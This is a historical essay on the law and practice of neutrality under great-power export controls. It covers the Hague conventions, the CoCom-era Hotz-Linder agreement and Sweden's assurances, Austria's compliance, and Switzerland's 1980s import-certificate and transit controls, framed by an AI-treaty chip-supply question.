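# How neutral states have behaved under export-control and sanctions pressure from great powers

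## What neutrality requires of a state's trade

Neutral states stay out of wars between other countries, but some of them make goods that a great power would like to keep from its rival. The United States pressed Switzerland, Austria and Sweden over such goods during the Cold War, and in 2022 Switzerland applied the European Union's sanctions on Russia. One proposal in AI governance is that a neutral country should make the chips with which rival states would check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. Whether its factory would be safe from a great power that wanted to stop deliveries to a rival depends in part on the law of neutrality, which covers much less of a country's trade than the word "neutral" suggests.

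### The Hague rules

The law of neutrality is the set of international rules that bind states that stay out of a war between others. It grew out of nineteenth-century custom, and in 1907 governments wrote much of it into two treaties at The Hague, Convention V on land war and Convention XIII on naval war. More than thirty states besides Switzerland have joined them and none has withdrawn, according to *Neutralität anderer Länder* (2026), a factsheet from the Swiss foreign ministry (EDA in German, FDFA in English). Most of the rules concern territory and troops. For example, belligerents may not move soldiers or supply convoys across neutral land, and the neutral state must not let them.

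The rules on trade are permissive. Under Article 7 of the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), a neutral state has no duty to prevent the export of arms, munitions or "anything which can be of use to an army or a fleet" to either side. Private arms makers in a neutral country may therefore sell to one belligerent or to both. The government may restrict these sales, but Article 9 requires it to apply any restriction impartially to both belligerents. A neutral that bans the sale of aircraft engines to one side must also ban it to the other. It does not have to ensure that both sides receive the same number of engines. If one side cannot pay or cannot get its ships through, the neutral's companies may still sell to the other.

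This freedom belongs to private firms. Article 6 of the *Convention (XIII) concerning the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* forbids the neutral state itself to supply war material of any kind to a belligerent, directly or indirectly. The Swiss government applies the same division to war in general. In *Neutralität und Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial* (2026), its foreign ministry, the EDA, explains that the army may not supply a belligerent with anything relevant to the war from its own stocks, while private exports remain open on equal terms. A private plant and a state plant making identical goods would therefore come under different rules once a war began, at least if the goods counted as war material. Neither convention lists what counts. The Swiss ministry accepts that dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, can count as war material, and gives drones as an example.

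### Outside a war

These duties apply only in a war between states. When critics asked in 2022 why Switzerland sold weapons to Saudi Arabia, which was fighting in Yemen, but not to Ukraine, the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) replied in *Questions and answers on Switzerland's neutrality* (2022) that the law of neutrality did not apply to Yemen because the conflict there was internal. The Cold War fell outside the law because it was not formally a war. The historian Jensen-Eriksen points out in *No room for neutrality?* (2019) that international law therefore placed no restrictions on the neutrals' foreign trade. Switzerland could have embargoed the Soviet Union completely, or sold it every machine tool the Swiss made, without breaching Convention V.

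That gap gave the neutrals freedom but also left them exposed. Article 9 restrains the neutral state, but nothing in either convention prevents a great power from refusing to sell to it, in peace or in war. The Swiss government claims that neutrals have a right to trade with anyone in wartime, including belligerents, in the FDFA's *White Paper on Neutrality* (1993), which is still the basis of its practice. But the paper also concedes that the belligerents of both world wars paid little heed to that right and that Switzerland had to make many commercial concessions. A wartime right that was so poorly respected in war could hardly have helped neutrals in peacetime. The United States broke no rule of neutrality law when it held back supplies to get Sweden and Switzerland to limit their eastern trade, which both agreed to do in 1951.

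Even in peacetime, a permanently neutral state must not do anything that would make neutrality impossible once war came. The Swiss ministry's *Neutralitätsrecht, Neutralitätspolitik & Neutralitätspraxis* (EDA, 2026) gives as its main examples joining an alliance with mutual defence obligations and letting foreign forces station themselves in the country. Neither concerns trade, and the White Paper says explicitly that permanent neutrality does not require a state to be neutral in economic matters. But it also notes that in 1993 Switzerland took more than 70 percent of its imports from the European Union and sent more than 58 percent of its exports there, and the government judged such ties to be as important for neutrality as the legal conventions.

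### What the law leaves open about sanctions

Neutrality's implications for sanctions are less clear. The Swiss ministry's *Neutralität und Sanktionen* (EDA, 2026) defines sanctions as non-military measures that states take to enforce international law, such as embargoes on goods, financial restrictions and entry bans. Targeted governments seldom accept that these measures enforce international law. The Hague Conventions do not mention sanctions. When they were written, war was a lawful way to settle a dispute, and a state that stayed out had little reason to punish either side.

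Under an older reading of neutrality law, a neutral state could not join economic sanctions, even to help the victim of an attack, because discriminating in its trade violated its duty of impartiality. The review essay *Neutrality, Sanctions, and Outcasting* discusses this view through *The Internationalists*, Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro's history of the outlawing of war. The Swiss government now reads the law more narrowly, holding that it neither requires nor forbids sanctions and that the duty of equal treatment applies only to goods that affect a belligerent's ability to fight.

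During the Kosovo conflict of 1998 and 1999, Switzerland adopted EU sanctions for the first time, against Yugoslavia, but left out the oil embargo. Yugoslavia had no oil of its own, so its ability to keep fighting depended directly on imports, and the Swiss government therefore classed oil as relevant to the war. That classification depended on what the oil would do for the army in that particular conflict, so it could not have been taken from a list drawn up beforehand. This makes it hard for firms and foreign customers to know in advance whether deliveries will continue.

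Some lawyers argue that the United Nations Charter, which bans aggressive war, has overtaken the duty of equal treatment. *Mandatory Neutrality Law* (Tang, 2026) describes the dispute over whether neutrality can still be mandatory under the Charter's system of collective security, or whether state practice has let the old rules lapse. The argument has also reached Swiss politics. Swissinfo's *Why Switzerland stopped short of formally sanctioning Ukraine* cites experts in international law who consider helping the victim of an attack compatible with neutrality. The Swiss government accepts part of this argument, holding that the law of neutrality does not prevent it from applying sanctions ordered by the UN Security Council. Sanctions without a Council mandate, like those of the EU, are contested, and both a neutral state and the power it has sanctioned can cite a respectable reading of the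 law.

### Legal duty and neutrality policy

Much of what people call neutrality is policy rather than law. Neutrality policy is what a neutral state chooses to do beyond its legal duties so that others believe it will stay neutral. Switzerland cannot change the law of neutrality alone, as the ministry explained in 2022, but it decides its own neutrality policy case by case. At the end of the 1940s, Sweden and Switzerland refused to join the Western embargo organisation on policy grounds, arguing that membership would not fit their neutral stance. According to Jensen-Eriksen, Swiss trade with the socialist countries was of limited economic importance but was useful because it let the Swiss show that they treated both sides equally.

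A neutral state's policy on sanctions can change greatly without any change in the law, as Switzerland's did between 1935 and 1990 under the 1907 Hague Conventions. EDA's *Historische Betrachtung der Neutralität* (2026) records that Switzerland applied the League of Nations' sanctions against Italy in 1935 and renounced sanctions altogether in 1938. When the UN imposed an embargo on Rhodesia in 1966, Switzerland did not join it but held its trade with Rhodesia at the average for an earlier period, a practice the Swiss call *courant normal*, or normal trade. In 1990 it applied UN sanctions against Iraq.

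The strictest version of Swiss policy dates from 1954, when the foreign ministry, under its jurist Rudolf Bindschedler, set out a doctrine of neutrality for internal use. The doctrine was not binding, and neither the government nor parliament ever ratified it. Legal Anthology's *Bindschedler Doktrin* notes that it nevertheless soon won recognition abroad, and many people took it for the official Swiss position. Neutral states always run this risk, because foreigners form expectations from their policies and may feel cheated when those policies change, even though the states are free to change them.

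On 27 September 2026, Swiss voters rejected a popular initiative that would have removed some of this freedom by writing strict neutrality into the constitution. It would have banned sanctions against belligerent states, except for UN sanctions and measures to stop circumvention. According to Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026), 70.1 percent of voters and every canton rejected it. Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said afterwards that the government would continue to decide on economic sanctions case by case, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026).

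### Three different footings

Switzerland, Austria and Sweden all called themselves neutral during the Cold War, but they had bound themselves to quite different degrees.

The great powers recognised Swiss neutrality in 1815, in the settlement after the Napoleonic Wars, and declared it to be "in the true political interest of all of Europe". The Swiss have always maintained that they chose the status themselves. In 1847 the Swiss Diet refused to list neutrality among the purposes of the new federation, reasoning that it was a means to an end and that the country might one day have to abandon it. The constitution mentions neutrality only in setting out the powers of government and parliament. The White Paper states that Switzerland may give up its neutrality unilaterally, whereas the legal article *Operation RUBICON* describes a commitment under international law to stay neutral in every future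 war between states. The two statements are probably compatible, since the commitment lasts only as long as Switzerland keeps the status.

Austria became neutral as part of a bargain to end its occupation by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which had begun in 1945. The Soviet government had long withheld its consent to ending the occupation, but in the Moscow Memorandum of 15 April 1955 it agreed to leave, and Austrian leaders agreed to permanent neutrality on the Swiss model. The four powers and Austria signed the State Treaty on 15 May. On 26 October, after the troops had left, Austria passed a constitutional law that declared the country permanently neutral and renounced all military alliances, as *Hidden Hands and Cross-Purposes* (2012) recounts. The Soviet Union had bargained for Austrian neutrality and so had a direct interest in how Austria kept it, but the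 bargain covered alliances and troops, not whom Austrian firms could supply.

Sweden's neutrality was not required by treaty or by its constitution. The Swiss jurist Bindschedler (1956) classed it as only a guideline for foreign policy, which carries no legal obligation and which a state may drop whenever circumstances change. Sweden stopped describing itself as neutral well before it joined NATO in 2024.

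### CoCom and the neutral producers

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee, tested all three. Through it, the United States and its allies jointly restricted strategic exports to communist countries from 1950 to 1994 to slow the growth of the Eastern bloc's military strength. They used export controls, rules that forbid firms to sell certain goods abroad or require them to get a government licence first. The United States had introduced strict controls in 1948, and at meetings in Paris in November 1949 and January 1950 it set up a common system with the European members of NATO, except Iceland.

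According to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the committee began with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. There was no treaty and quite possibly no written agreement of any kind. Members decided unanimously and in secret, and the committee had no power to enforce its decisions. In the early years, much of the pressure to comply came from American aid to Western Europe, which reached almost $6.3 billion in 1949, when trade between Western and Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion.

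The members kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods. Most disputes were over the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods such as metalworking machinery, jet engines and computers. Members embargoed the most sensitive items unless the whole committee granted an exception, limited the quantities of others, and allowed some sales if the exporting country monitored how the buyer used the goods. By one estimate, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and shrank to 118 by July 1958.

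An embargo of this kind works only if the buyer cannot get the goods elsewhere. Switzerland and Sweden had both come through the Second World War with their industry intact, and both could make many of the goods that CoCom members had stopped selling. Controlled goods could also be diverted through them, meaning shipped to a permitted country and then on to a forbidden one. In the early 1950s the Czechoslovak authorities made considerable efforts to import through Switzerland and Sweden what they could no longer buy directly from CoCom countries.

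Representatives of the neutrals sometimes ridiculed the idea that their exports could matter to an economy as large as the Soviet one. They had a point about volume, but Jensen-Eriksen finds the Western worry understandable, partly because neutral sales affected the alliance itself. European members did not want to ban the sale of goods that the communist countries could buy from someone else, since their firms would lose the orders and the embargo would be no more effective. American officials recognised that it would be hard to hold the allies to strict controls if the neutrals sold freely.

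The Americans could counter diversion fairly directly through re-export control, a rule that goods bought from one country may not go on to a third without the first country's consent. A neutral state could accept this rule without much embarrassment because the goods came from America. But goods the neutrals made themselves, such as Swedish ball bearings and Swiss machine tools, carried no American conditions, and international law did not oblige either country to withhold them from the Soviet Union. To stop those sales, Washington used neutral industry's dependence on American technology and raw materials as leverage.

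## How withheld supplies brought the neutrals into the Western embargo

The Swiss had faced similar pressure a few years earlier. In 1941 the United States froze Swiss gold held in New York, and the Allies boycotted companies that traded with the Axis powers. In the spring of 1946 a delegation under the diplomat Walter Stucki went to Washington to get Swiss assets released and the boycott lifted. Stucki planned to wear down the Allied demands gradually, but the Americans told his delegation to go home if it would not change its mind. He reported to Bern that the Allies could make Swiss lives "quite miserable", according to Dodis' *The Washington Agreement of 1946* (2016), an article from the research centre that publishes Switzerland's diplomatic papers. Under the agreement of 25 May 1946, Switzerland handed over gold worth 250 million francs and promised the Allies half the proceeds of German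 accounts in Swiss banks. It paid the gold "without recognition of a legal obligation", but the sum was only slightly smaller than the one the Swiss had called impossible. Five years later the Swiss settled the question of exports to the East in much the same way, conceding a good deal in practice without admitting any duty to do so.

### Licences as leverage

In the Cold War the Americans' main tool was the export licence. In December 1947 the US National Security Council decided to require licences for all exports to Europe to keep strategic goods from reaching the Eastern bloc. From March 1948 sellers needed individual licences. Niklas Stenlås and Mikael Nilsson trace these rules in their chapter of Eloranta and Ojala's *East-West Trade and the Cold War* (2005). A Swedish steelworks could now buy American equipment only with the approval of an official in Washington, who could delay a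 decision without announcing the delay or calling it a sanction.

Economic aid gave the Americans less leverage over these two neutrals. Switzerland received no direct Marshall Plan aid and was a creditor in the European payments system. Sweden had taken loans and conditional grants but did not plan to ask for direct aid in the coming year. *Trade Between the Soviet Bloc and Sweden and Switzerland*, a spring 1951 review by the American Special Committee on East–West Trade, found no reason to end aid to either country. It reported that, apart from a few pending cases, the United States would license no goods on CoCom's embargo list for export to Switzerland while it waited for a Swiss answer on export controls.

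The policy behind this was harsher on neutrals than on allies. In February, American heads of mission in Eastern Europe had recommended that Washington secure the cooperation of countries outside CoCom, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on their conference. In April the staff of the National Security Council drafted a licensing policy known as NSC 104/2. For a CoCom member, officials were to refuse a licence only if the resulting cut in exports to the East would matter more to American security than the harm to the ally, and only if the ally had declined to give assurances. For Switzerland, they were to refuse every licence for goods on the embargo list, without having to weigh the damage to Swiss industry, until the Swiss promised to embargo those goods too, though the Secretary of Commerce could make exceptions. The same rule would apply to Sweden as soon as it could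 be imposed without upsetting the talks then under way.

American pressure worked better in private. In 1946 the American government sent a note objecting to a trade agreement under which Sweden would supply the Soviet Union with up to a billion kronor of goods on credit. The Swedish negotiators more or less had to conclude the deal, because backing out would have looked like obedience. According to an American telegram quoted by Jensen-Eriksen, the Swiss warned in January 1949 that if their talks with the Americans became public, their government would have to "deny flatly" any intention of cooperating.

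### Switzerland's "normal" and "essential" trade

In December 1950 the Swiss government, the Federal Council, decided to monitor trade in certain goods. In January 1951 it introduced import certificates, government documents assuring the supplier country that controlled goods would stay in Switzerland unless the authorities approved their re-export. The certificates covered American goods but not own-origin goods, meaning goods that count as made in the neutral country itself. For these the Swiss offered *courant normal*, under which they would keep selling strategic goods to Eastern Europe, but no more than in 1949 and 1950. Heinrich Homberger, the chief spokesman of the Swiss business federation and a dominant figure in trade policy, had proposed such a limit to prevent the accusation that Switzerland was profiting while CoCom members held back.

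This satisfied the British and French governments but not the Americans, who blocked 40 Swiss purchases in April 1951, as the historian Klaus Ammann recounts in Eloranta and Ojala. In June the Swiss reintroduced controls on strategic goods and invited an American delegation to Bern, hoping to avoid the impression that they were acting only under pressure. The Swiss called the meetings conversations, while the Americans insisted on negotiations.

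The talks opened on 2 July between Jean Hotz, the head of the Swiss government's trade division, and Harold Linder, a deputy assistant secretary of state. Linder's account survives in two secret telegrams that Patterson, the American minister in Bern, sent to Washington, both titled *The Minister in Switzerland (Patterson) to the Secretary of State* (3 July 1951 and 4 July 1951).

Much of the argument was over how much trade counted as normal. The Swiss put their trade in the listed goods at about $5 million a year and proposed to license new orders up to the 1949–50 level. Contracts they had already signed would be additional, and about $6 million of these fell due in 1951. The Swiss presented their limit as restraint, but Linder's team calculated that exports that year might reach nearly twice the level the Swiss called normal. That level was already well above the 1947–48 average of about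 $3 million. The proposed quotas also included $1 million of goods that Switzerland did not produce, such as nickel and diamonds, and some $125,000 of goods on the American atomic energy list. Linder cabled that this concept of normal trade was "wholly unacceptable".

The Swiss figures were also incomplete. They covered only the 102 items that the Americans, British and French had added to CoCom's embargo list, not the items originally on it. The Swiss said they had thought the 102 items were the whole list, and that they had contacted about 900 firms to compile even these statistics. Linder thought they might have misunderstood, but he replied that the Americans could not agree to a deal after seeing only part of the figures.

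At the second meeting, on 3 July, Linder told the Swiss that his objective was "no quota". They answered that an embargo was "impossible" in their special position and that neutrality required normal trade. Linder replied that Switzerland needed Western supplies to produce what it sold to the East, and depended on the East for few essentials. Homberger asked what would happen to the licences for Swiss purchases in the United States. Linder said that he could not possibly recommend them under existing circumstances. The American delegation left convinced that its firmness had shaken the Swiss and that some practical solution was possible.

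The two sides reached the Hotz-Linder agreement, an oral "gentlemen's agreement", on 23 July. Linder dropped his demand for a complete ban and accepted a ban in principle, with exceptions in justified cases. The Swiss gave up normal trade in goods on the embargo list and agreed to restrict it to what they called essential trade, or *courant essentiel*. The quotas for the following year were 8.4 million francs for these goods and 65 million francs for goods on CoCom's second list, which its members limited but did not ban. The first quota was worth about $2 million, whereas in July the Swiss had wanted $5 million in new orders for only part of the embargo list. Swiss exporters used half of the first quota and less than a sixth of the second.

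Switzerland avoided a formal treaty to preserve its neutrality on paper, the historian Sacha Zala, director of Dodis, explains in Wong Sak Hoi's *Five events that shaped contemporary Swiss-American relations* (2024). The Federal Council maintained that the terms safeguarded its neutrality policy, according to the introduction to a volume of Dodis' *Documents Diplomatiques Suisses* (2001). But the introduction also states that Washington practically forced Bern to take account of the American lists if it wanted to avoid sanctions on the American market.

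Historians have argued since about whether the agreement was compatible with neutrality. André Schaller, who wrote the most cited study of it, thinks it was, though he accepts that the Swiss delegation yielded to pressure. Ammann disagrees, and considers the question irrelevant because Switzerland had never been economically neutral. Schaller is surely right about the law, since the Hague rules did not apply to the Cold War. The agreement is harder to reconcile with neutrality policy, because the Swiss government had to hide it from one side, presumably expecting that side to trust Swiss neutrality less if it found out.

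The Federal Council ended the agreement in September 1954, after CoCom had relaxed its embargo, but continued to restrict strategic exports. The Soviet side complained that the restrictions were still too strict. The Swiss could show that the agreement had little effect on their foreign trade as a whole, but machine exports had suffered.

### Sweden's unofficial assurances

The Swedish government tried to forestall the pressure. At talks on joint export controls in Paris in January 1949, it had claimed to control no exports except weapons. Dag Hammarskjöld, the senior official who represented Sweden there and later became Secretary-General of the United Nations, disliked this position. He feared that Sweden would end up on the wrong side of the embargo and that the Americans would treat it like an Eastern bloc country. He suggested widening the Swedish definition of contraband, which the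 government did control, to include the embargoed goods. A law of December 1949 followed this approach, and the Swedes heard that their controls were more efficient than those of many CoCom members.

Despite the praise, the Americans began to withhold or delay licences for Sweden in April 1950, and the State Department indicated that the reason was Sweden's continuing trade with the East. After the Korean War broke out that summer, Swedish companies' orders also lost priority. Following American reports that the Soviet atomic bomb programme was using Swedish equipment, Sweden stopped licensing exports of such equipment altogether. This hit the steelmaker Sandviken hard, because it could no longer sell the equipment to the West either.

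In October 1950 Sweden agreed to prevent the re-export of Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. It added that it sold its own "war materials" only to traditional customers, none of them behind the Iron Curtain. The Americans wanted more, and continued to limit and delay sales of strategic materials to Sweden. The Special Committee on East–West Trade noted that by the following spring, in connection with talks about its pending American licences, Sweden was giving assurances that it would not export specific strategic items "regardless of source", which included goods made in Sweden.

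Walton Butterworth, the American ambassador in Stockholm, told Hammarskjöld in early 1951 that case-by-case assurances were no longer enough. Hammarskjöld refused to join formal multilateral discussions but was willing to talk to the Americans alone. On 15 June the two men reached an understanding. Sweden gave general assurances that it would not re-export American strategic goods to the East and that it would avoid selling its own there "if possible". It would also keep the American embassy informed. Its 1946 agreement with the Soviet Union could remain in force until it expired.

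The words "if possible" gave Sweden some leeway, which it needed because it bought large quantities of coal and coke from Poland. Jensen-Eriksen describes the understanding as unofficial, but Stenlås and Nilsson, in Eloranta and Ojala, call it a signed treaty. If it was a treaty, Sweden could hardly claim that it accepted no formal obligations.

The Americans also put pressure directly on SKF, the Swedish ball-bearing maker. A few months into the Korean War, the State Department told the Swedish foreign ministry that Soviet tanks in Korea contained SKF bearings of a special type used to mount the turret. SKF denied having exported any such bearings since the Second World War, and pointed to a plant in eastern Germany that it no longer controlled. The Americans then changed their account and said the bearings were a standard model. SKF conceded that this was possible, but noted that the bearings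 might equally have come from the United States, which had sold bearings to the Soviet Union before the embargo.

SKF had little to gain from winning the argument, because it remembered its wartime experiences and wanted at all costs to avoid publicity or an American blacklist. A quarter of its exports went to Eastern Europe, and by its own estimate 90 percent of these were of embargoed types, or more than a fifth of all its exports. It offered to give up this business except for orders already placed. CoCom members were then still exploring whether to embargo ball bearings at all. The Swedish foreign ministry, which had let SKF negotiate alone, thought the company had gone too far. SKF later discovered that it had promised more than it needed to, and both it and the ministry then argued that the same rules should apply to all Western countries. Polish buyers who could not get bearings from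 Sweden bought them from NATO countries, and concluded that the Swedes had become "more Catholic than the Pope".

The economic historian Birgit Karlsson notes that Sweden gave the two blocs opposite accounts of its policy. It told the West that its actions mattered more than what it formally joined, while telling the East that it was not discriminating because it had no formal policy of discrimination. Swedish officials had already taken a similar approach to Marshall Plan inspections. The Americans had the right to make end-use checks, which established who was using controlled goods and for what. In practice, the Swedish authorities supervised the goods themselves and invited the Americans along when they asked to inspect them.

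Swedish companies were instructed to refuse communist orders for goods on the CoCom lists unless the government approved the sale. They were to hide the reason from the customer by claiming that they lacked production capacity or raw materials. A buyer in Warsaw or Moscow therefore could not tell a real shortage from an embargo, and the government could deny that an embargo existed.

The United States also rewarded cooperation. In February 1952 the president made Sweden eligible to buy military equipment from the US government. That summer, in an exchange of notes, Sweden promised not to re-export such equipment without permission. Sweden made most of its own weapons but needed foreign technology to build the most advanced ones, so the new access gave it another reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

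The Swedish and Swiss governments knew of each other's difficulties, but each bargained with the Americans alone. Dodis lists a Swiss record of talks in Stockholm with Hammarskjöld, Prime Minister Tage Erlander and Foreign Minister Östen Undén, in which the two sides exchanged information on East-West trade.

### Austria before and after neutrality

During the occupation the Americans controlled Austria's trade from inside the country. In *Austria*, Rathkolb (2006) established from American files that the Americans developed a control programme with Chancellor Leopold Figl and Foreign Minister Karl Gruber in the autumn of 1948. Between 1948 and 1951 an American body, the Vienna Screening Committee, examined more than 4,500 applications to export American goods to Austria and reported 380, about one in twelve, to the Department of Commerce for refusal. The low share fits the Western governments'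 aims of keeping goods from the Soviets while also rebuilding the Austrian economy.

Austrian ministries cooperated even where it was risky. The Soviet authorities ran a group of companies in Austria, and the trade ministry feared that the Soviets would block transport through their zone if it rejected these companies' export applications. It nevertheless showed all the applications to the American embassy and turned down many for lack of foreign exchange. In 1952 the Austrians asked the Americans for permission to swap 1,354 tons of steel for 60,000 tons of coal briquettes from the Soviet zone of Germany, and had to reduce the deal under American pressure.

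When Austria became neutral in October 1955, the embargo there formally tightened in one respect. Goods such as brass pipes and sheet brass now counted as embargoed throughout the country, whereas before the Soviet withdrawal, firms in the Soviet zone could in theory have exported them to the East. But enforcement probably weakened. Austria liberalised its trade in December 1955, and according to Jensen-Eriksen the government could no longer monitor imports and exports carefully.

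Some Austrians thought that neutrality should give them more freedom, and cited a clause on equal treatment in trade. The Americans replied that violations would stop Marshall Plan payments and deliveries of surplus goods, and would endanger imports from the United States. They still had much to withhold, since they had not yet handed over the Marshall Plan funds held in Austria. When politicians in Lower Austria proposed in December 1955 to borrow up to 800 million schillings from the Soviet Union, American diplomats also warned that this could make future Western loans harder to get or rule them out.

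In a report to the cabinet on 15 February 1956, Figl, by then foreign minister, recommended complying with the embargo. He said that an "instinct for economic self-preservation" forced Austria to do so, and that it might otherwise become the target of an embargo itself. He added that the American embassy had made serious protests.

Two years later, in May 1958, Chancellor Julius Raab asked the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, for an exemption to sell a rolling mill to a Czechoslovak customer. The order was worth $1.9 million, of which $976,000 would go to Siemens-Schuckert, a company that the Soviets had run during the occupation. The request failed, and Raab publicly criticised Dulles's "intransigent attitude", whereas the Swiss and Swedes had carefully avoided complaining in public. He also tried to arrange the sale covertly through a Canadian group and the Soviet Union. Rathkolb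 could not establish whether it went through.

### Coercion or shared anti-communism

According to Jensen-Eriksen, the simple explanation is that the neutrals had to comply because the Americans would otherwise have retaliated. But he thinks this cannot be the whole explanation, since many people in the neutral countries saw the Soviet Union and communism as a threat.

The case that coercion brought the neutrals into the embargo rests mainly on timing. Switzerland had an arrangement that satisfied Britain and France, and it accepted a tighter one only after the Americans had blocked its purchases. Sweden gave its general assurances after more than a year of withheld and delayed licences. Figl's report also supports this explanation, and because it was internal, he was not writing to impress the Americans or the public. He may have picked the argument most likely to persuade ministers who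 wanted to trade with the East. But if hostility to communism had been enough to persuade them, he would hardly have needed to warn them of an embargo against Austria.

There is also good evidence that anti-communism was a motive. E. A. W. Bullock, a British Foreign Office official who followed the talks with the Swiss, suspected that they were "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians". Sweden cooperated secretly with the American and British militaries on a scale that is hard to explain by a shortage of industrial supplies. Austrian officials began helping with the embargo in 1948, when Soviet troops occupied part of their country and they had good reason to fear them. SKF's assurance that it belonged decidedly to the Western side is weaker evidence, because the company was talking to people who could blacklist it.

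Some of the evidence fits either explanation. Sweden's contraband law came four months before the Americans first held back licences, which makes it look voluntary, but Hammarskjöld had proposed the change because he feared exclusion. The Swiss left much of their quotas unused, perhaps because exporters did not want to help the Soviet bloc. But Jensen-Eriksen mentions other reasons, including cumbersome Soviet trade bureaucracy, a lack of interest in Eastern European products and fear of American countermeasures. Whatever its motive, the Swiss government could give up trade with the Soviet Union with little harm to most of the economy. That trade stayed below one percent of Swiss foreign trade between 1945 and 1970, according to *Swiss economic relations with the Soviet Union during the Cold War* (2014), although some machine makers considered it vital.

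Anti-communism seems to explain why the neutrals were willing to cooperate at all and why their officials worked so easily with the Americans, but it does not explain how strict the controls became. The Swiss disliked Soviet communism as much in early July 1951 as they did three weeks later, yet in early July they were still asking to sell at 1949–50 levels, on top of their existing contracts.

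## How Switzerland enforced controls without joining CoCom

By the 1980s Swiss officials ran export controls that did much of what CoCom wanted, under Swiss rules that never mentioned it. The fullest account is the CIA's *Switzerland* (1987), a study by agency lawyers that was kept secret until 2012. The lawyers wrote it for a committee concerned with the loss of Western technology to the Soviet bloc, so they were looking for weaknesses, and they relied partly on conversations with American and Swiss officials. But they appended translations of the Swiss rules, and Swiss ministers described the same system in parliament.

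The legal basis for the system was a 1982 foreign trade law that allowed the Federal Council to restrict imports, exports and transit when foreign measures damaged important Swiss economic interests. Formally, Switzerland controlled its exports to protect itself from the effects of other countries' export controls, and took no position on whether the Soviet Union should have the goods.

### From application to re-export

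Before licensing the export of an American computer on the control lists to a Swiss firm, the US Department of Commerce would ask for an import certificate, known in Switzerland as a Swiss Blue. The firm had to be established in Switzerland and entered in the trade register. It applied to the Division of Import and Export Control on a four-sheet form, the second sheet of which was the certificate itself. On the first sheet, the firm described the computer in enough detail for an inspector to identify it later and signed a promise not to re-export it without permission.

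The division then checked the firm. Each reviewer handled firms from one part of the alphabet and so came to know most of the applicants. For a newcomer, the reviewer looked in the telephone directory and the trade register to see whether the firm was likely to have a use for such a computer. The reviewer asked further questions if the firm gave a post-office box as its address or named a freight forwarder as the final recipient. If the firm already had a foreign buyer in mind, the division turned it down, because the certificate was meant to keep the computer in Switzerland. Otherwise it usually stamped the form within two or three days. Well-known firms could get a special certificate that let them import freely up to a set value.

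The firm sent the Swiss Blue to its American supplier, who submitted it with the application for an export licence. The Department of Commerce kept the certificate and decided on the licence. When the computer reached Switzerland, the firm had to prove its arrival by either noting the certificate's number on the customs declaration or sending in the duty receipt and the supplier's invoice. After six months the division wrote to firms that had not done so. Every month it sent foreign authorities a list of expired certificates for which it had no proof of arrival.

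If the firm later sold the computer to another Swiss company, it had to pass on the promise in writing. To sell it abroad, the firm needed a Swiss export licence, which the division would grant only if the American authorities agreed. Authorities in other CoCom countries often ignored Swiss requests for such agreement. Swiss officials told the CIA that they refused permission in those cases, because they would not decide for themselves whether a sale complied with CoCom's rules.

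In *Wirtschaftsspionage und illegaler Technologietransfer*, the member of parliament Spalti (1986) asked the Federal Council what it was doing about the illegal transfer of technology. The Council's public written answer of 3 March 1986 agrees with the CIA's account on the trade register, the proof of arrival and the written promise from domestic buyers. It added that supplier countries accepted these guarantees in principle as sufficient for licensing exports to Switzerland. The two governments did not agree, however, on how well the procedure worked.

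### The Red Export List

Switzerland required an export licence for every product on its own control list, which officials called the Red Export List, so that customs officers had a reason to stop goods that importers had promised not to re-export. The CIA's lawyers found that the Swiss had derived the list directly from CoCom's and updated it when CoCom's changed. The ordinance referred only to goods whose export "the country of origin" restricted, so its wording would have applied equally to Soviet and American export controls.

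The Swiss government was open about where its list came from. *Interpellation Jaggi* (1984) records a parliamentary question about whether Switzerland could claim to trade with everyone while applying a boycott, and whether it would follow CoCom if CoCom lengthened its list. The Federal Council answered that changes in its trading partners' controls would, as a rule, inevitably carry over to the Swiss list. It denied having joined the embargo, arguing that requiring a licence for an export was not the same as banning it. Jaggi declared herself only partly satisfied. The distinction between licensing and banning was real, because Switzerland granted licences to export listed goods to the Soviet bloc, but it had also accepted a list on which it had no vote.

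In its answer to Spalti, the Federal Council explained that Swiss goods on the list, like imported ones, had needed licences since 1951, because otherwise an importer could have relabelled a foreign machine as Swiss and sent it east. The requirement also let officials see how much Swiss industry was selling to the bloc.

Few of these officials were experts in advanced technology. The division could send an application to the VSM, the Swiss manufacturers' association, or to a chemical trade association to help decide whether a product matched the specifications on the list. Both associations did this work under government supervision. The state therefore didn't have to employ its own engineers, but an association of exporters helped decide whether exports needed a licence. The CIA's lawyers heard conflicting reports of how often officials consulted the VSM about individual sales to the East.

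Like the neutrals, the smaller CoCom members relied on industry advisers, according to the US National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*. Other members suspected these countries of using the advice to pass commercial intelligence to their own producers.

### Goods in transit

Until the end of 1985, the system covered goods that entered or left Switzerland but not goods in bonded warehouses, which legally had done neither. A trader could have an American computer sent to such a warehouse, readdress it and send it on to a country that the Americans would not have approved. The Federal Council admitted that this threatened Switzerland's standing as a trustworthy destination for controlled technology, and with it the country's supply of that technology. It also called the growing use of Swiss territory for such deals highly questionable on grounds of neutrality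 policy.

From 1 January 1986 Switzerland banned the transit of listed goods unless the shipper could prove that the country of origin allowed their delivery to the final destination. Taking goods out of a bonded warehouse counted as transit. In practice shippers had ten days to produce the papers before customs seized the goods. Traders could no longer upgrade controlled equipment in the warehouses, and needed special permission to repair it.

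Customs made a large exception for shipments to members of the European Community and the European Free Trade Association, which it assumed were lawful. It asked for papers only if something looked suspicious. Those countries included Austria and Finland, whose re-export controls the CIA's lawyers considered much weaker than Switzerland's. A diverter could therefore declare Vienna as the destination and send the goods on from there. Swiss officials said they could not check the papers for every shipment that crossed the country.

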